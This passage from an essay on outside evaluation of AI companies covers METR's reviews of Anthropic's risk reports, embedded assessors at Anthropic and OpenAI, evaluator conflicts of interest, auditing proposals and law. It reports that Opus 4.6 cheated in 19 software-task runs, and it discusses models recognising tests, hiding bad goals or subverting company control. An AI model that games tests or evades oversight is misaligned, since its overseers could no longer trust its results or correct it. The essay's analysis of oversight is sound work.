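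METR had to take many of the other answers on trust. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, and Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the newer model.

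Anthropic addressed many of the criticisms before either document was published. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might be capable of simple bad reasoning without writing it down, in which case reading its chain of thought would not reveal it.

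METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined the same kind of argument for Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and read the five passages the company was withholding from the public. It thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little, though some information from one passage could have been released with less downside. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible.

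METR had two major disagreements with the reasoning. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's tests of its values as tests, and behave better in them than elsewhere. It also thought the report contained little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do, since the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR was also "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

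METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who had to approve a model before its release would lack that evidence and have to ask the company for better tests or accept more uncertainty.

The March review also shows the value of an evaluator that does its own testing. While measuring the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 could complete, METR caught the model cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. It warned that the comparison is rough because its methods had differed between the two models. METR used the cheating as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests had found all the model's bad behaviour, which it could not have done from the company's report alone.

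For both reviews, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic check the text before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the first review. In the second, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the March review. Even an unused veto can influence a reviewer, who knows while writing that the company could block publication. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted to limit the company's redaction rights in future.

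### Assessors inside the companies

Evaluators had complained for some time that they saw models too late. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, gave several reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) why testing the final version shortly before release is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, months before its release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all uses of the model. Apollo pointed out that the summer's attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, arose much earlier in development than the stage outsiders usually tested.

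In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company supplied the team's equipment and workspace and could require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not veto the team's reports.

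The announcement also includes a conflict-of-interest rule that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's staff now use Anthropic's computers in Anthropic's offices, so they depend on it operationally to some extent. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also names as an evaluator, is a harder case. It has a commercial interest in Claude's success even if it owns no shares, because the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

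METR soon published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on its new access. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

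In the earlier reviews, the redactions were small and did not affect any major conclusion. Evaluators now see more material, including more that a company has reason to keep secret. Readers of the November assessment are still laymen in Merton's sense, because they cannot check the argument themselves. But they are better off than readers of a system card, because the people they must trust have seen the evidence and hold no shares in the company.

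OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally mean a minimum wait before someone moves between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Apollo and Transluce describe the terms most fully.

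Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control, and will publish two reports, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

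Suppose the biologist tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that her team stopped prompting a week early. Under that clause, the researcher cannot report this on her word alone. The company chooses whether to confirm it, even though her claim calls the company's own decision into question. The rule makes some sense because employees can be mistaken or accidentally reveal secrets. But Apollo would still learn from the conversation where to look.

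Transluce has a shorter pilot, lasting six weeks from early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not like an employee's. Its staff will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, and can run some of their own tests on a few models. OpenAI had to approve each staff member, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

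Critics thought Sam Altman had promised more in September, when he said evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to set it up, but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise.

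| Arrangement | Comment | Repeat | Withhold approval | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2025 review | Yes | No, though METR had tested the models separately | No | Anthropic checked the text |
| METR's March 2026 review | Yes | No, though METR had tested the model separately | No | Redaction and a general veto |
| METR inside Anthropic | Yes | In part, using internal tools | No | Redaction |
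| Apollo inside OpenAI | Yes | In part, within an agreed scope | No | Redaction, and confirmation of what employees say |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Yes | In part, on a few models | No | Redaction, and nothing on internal models |

None of OpenAI's four assessors would repeat the biologist's pathogen test, because this first phase covers how models behave and whether the company's safeguards work during training and internal use. Anthropic's list includes SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological threats and could plausibly repeat the test. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also commissioned outside tests before its releases, including one of how well GPT-5 could plan laboratory work, but it describes these as supplements to its own tests.

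### What evaluators depend on

An outside evaluator without shares can still have reasons to please the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent nor adequately staffed, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's conflict rule excludes relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends. Friendship is a reasonable concern, given that the flat-fee advisers in the valuation experiment took their client's side without any financial reason to.

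Gyges is clearly right about authority, since a bank supervisor has legal powers and the bank cannot ask her to leave. His claim that METR's ties prove it will not criticise is weaker. METR publicly rejected the argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and five months later Anthropic invited METR into its offices. This suggests that a bad review does not automatically end the relationship, but outsiders cannot see whether other evaluators lost access, or never got it, because a company expected them to be harsh.

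METR also works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. FDA advisers with ties to several competing companies voted much like those with no ties. If the same holds here, an evaluator that assesses several companies is less likely to be biased than one that relies on a single company, but its clients may all want mild reports.

AI companies do not pay the non-profits among these evaluators. Transluce says that neither it nor its staff will accept payment for the OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and computing credits. METR announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists.

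The other two assessors at OpenAI have more complicated finances. Apollo sells a product for monitoring AI systems and, according to Open Philanthropy's grant records, has received grants from that organisation. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Goodfire's announcement of its $50 million funding round in 2025 lists Anthropic among the investors, so OpenAI has let in an assessor that is partly owned by its main rival. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

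Donations create a weaker link between an evaluator and a company's share price. Anthropic's employees have pledged a great deal of equity to charity, and organisations that work on AI safety are obvious recipients. If a fifth of an evaluator's $20 million budget came from such donors, and their giving moved with the share price, a 5 per cent fall would cost it $200,000. That is about half of what the biologist would lose, but it would come out of the organisation's budget rather than anyone's savings. Refusing money from AI companies does not remove this link, so evaluators should publish the names of their large donors and what those donors own.

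Future jobs are probably a bigger problem, because they affect individuals. Suppose an evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of later joining the company she assesses, and the job would pay her $3 million more over four years than she would otherwise earn. If a harsh report cut that chance to one in twenty, it would cost her $150,000 in expectation, more than three times the $41,500 that the biologist stood to lose by her finding. These figures are invented, and a rigorous report might just as easily get her hired. But an outside evaluator can have a larger stake in pleasing a company than its own employees have, and a list of shareholders would not reveal it.

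The American cooling-off rule for auditors bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year. An organization that evaluates AI models could go further and ask its staff not to accept a job at a company for a year or two after assessing it, though it would have to pay them enough to make up for the lost opportunity.

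### Proposed standards

The most detailed proposal is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors with deep access to confidential information to verify companies' safety claims and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Their recommendations on independence include:

- no direct equity in the audited company for lead auditors;
- compulsory disclosure of financial relationships;
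- cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors;
- standard contract terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor;
- urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four *AI Assurance Levels*. At the lowest level, which they consider the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and look at the whole organisation. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. METR's 2025 review illustrates the difference. METR asked the right questions, but a company determined to mislead it could have answered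 most of them falsely.

Brundage and colleagues would also create a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This seems to me the most valuable of their institutional proposals, because an auditor that could lose its accreditation for a lenient report has a reason not to write one to please the client. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of the market they describe, but the rules they recommend would also constrain their own employers.

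The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare agreements that companies now negotiate separately. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator that accepted worse conditions would lose only some credibility.

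Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published four areas for testing and seven principles, one of which gives companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers routinely allow this delay, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a finding that a company's reasoning is poor, because publishing it gives attackers nothing to exploit.

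### The Gujarat experiment

None of these proposals has had a controlled test in AI, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire an outside firm each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 plants over two years, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

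In the reformed half, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so no plant could reward or punish them. Independent engineers did *back-checks*, repeating some of the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the readings they reported were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on the plants assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them, so the difference came from the arrangement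 and not from the kind of firm.

The plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a normal distribution, that would make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58 per cent of the comparison plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

This is better evidence than the studies of analysts or credit ratings, because the researchers assigned the new system at random among real businesses. However, they changed every part of the system at once, so the results do not show how much each part contributed, and the fixed fee was also higher than plants had usually paid. The auditors in Gujarat were also mostly falsifying readings, probably knowingly, which is different from an honest assessor leaning towards the answer she wants.

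Some parts would be easier to copy for AI than others:

| Part of the reform | What an AI version would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A pool of approved evaluators, and somebody other than the company to draw from it | Few organisations have the skills |
| Central payment | A fund to which all the leading companies contribute | Companies would have to agree, or a law would have to make them |
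| Back-checks | A second team that reruns a random sample of tests on a saved copy of the same model | Works for scored tests, much less for judgments |
| Pay for accuracy | A later measurement to compare with the first | Nobody can measure the true risk of a rare disaster |

Central payment looks like the easiest to adopt. A fund of $50 million a year would equal about 0.15 per cent of the revenue Anthropic alone reported for nine months of 2026. Each company picks its own assessors, and OpenAI also approves the individuals. If a pool of assessors had all passed security checks in advance, someone other than the company could choose among them without exposing secrets to unvetted people.

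Back-checks would help most with the parts of an assessment that a second team can score. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $2 million a year, and softening a report raises the chance of renewal by 20 percentage points, which is worth $400,000. If a second team checks one report in five and always detects softening, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $2 million to make honesty more profitable. If the second team detects softening only one time in four, the penalty has to exceed $8 million. Reliable detection is more likely for a coding test with automatic grading than for a judgment about whether a risk is "low" or "very low", where two honest teams could disagree and neither could prove the other wrong.

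The regulator is the hardest part to copy for AI models. Plants cleaned up because the new reports went to an agency that could punish polluters. A truthful report on an AI model instead goes to the company's executives, and to the public in redacted form.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require any involvement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not a statute, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

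The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models but lets them do the testing themselves. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already shown to be safe, or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

The European Commission can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This comes closest to the power to withhold approval, but a company does not need the Commission's consent to release a model.
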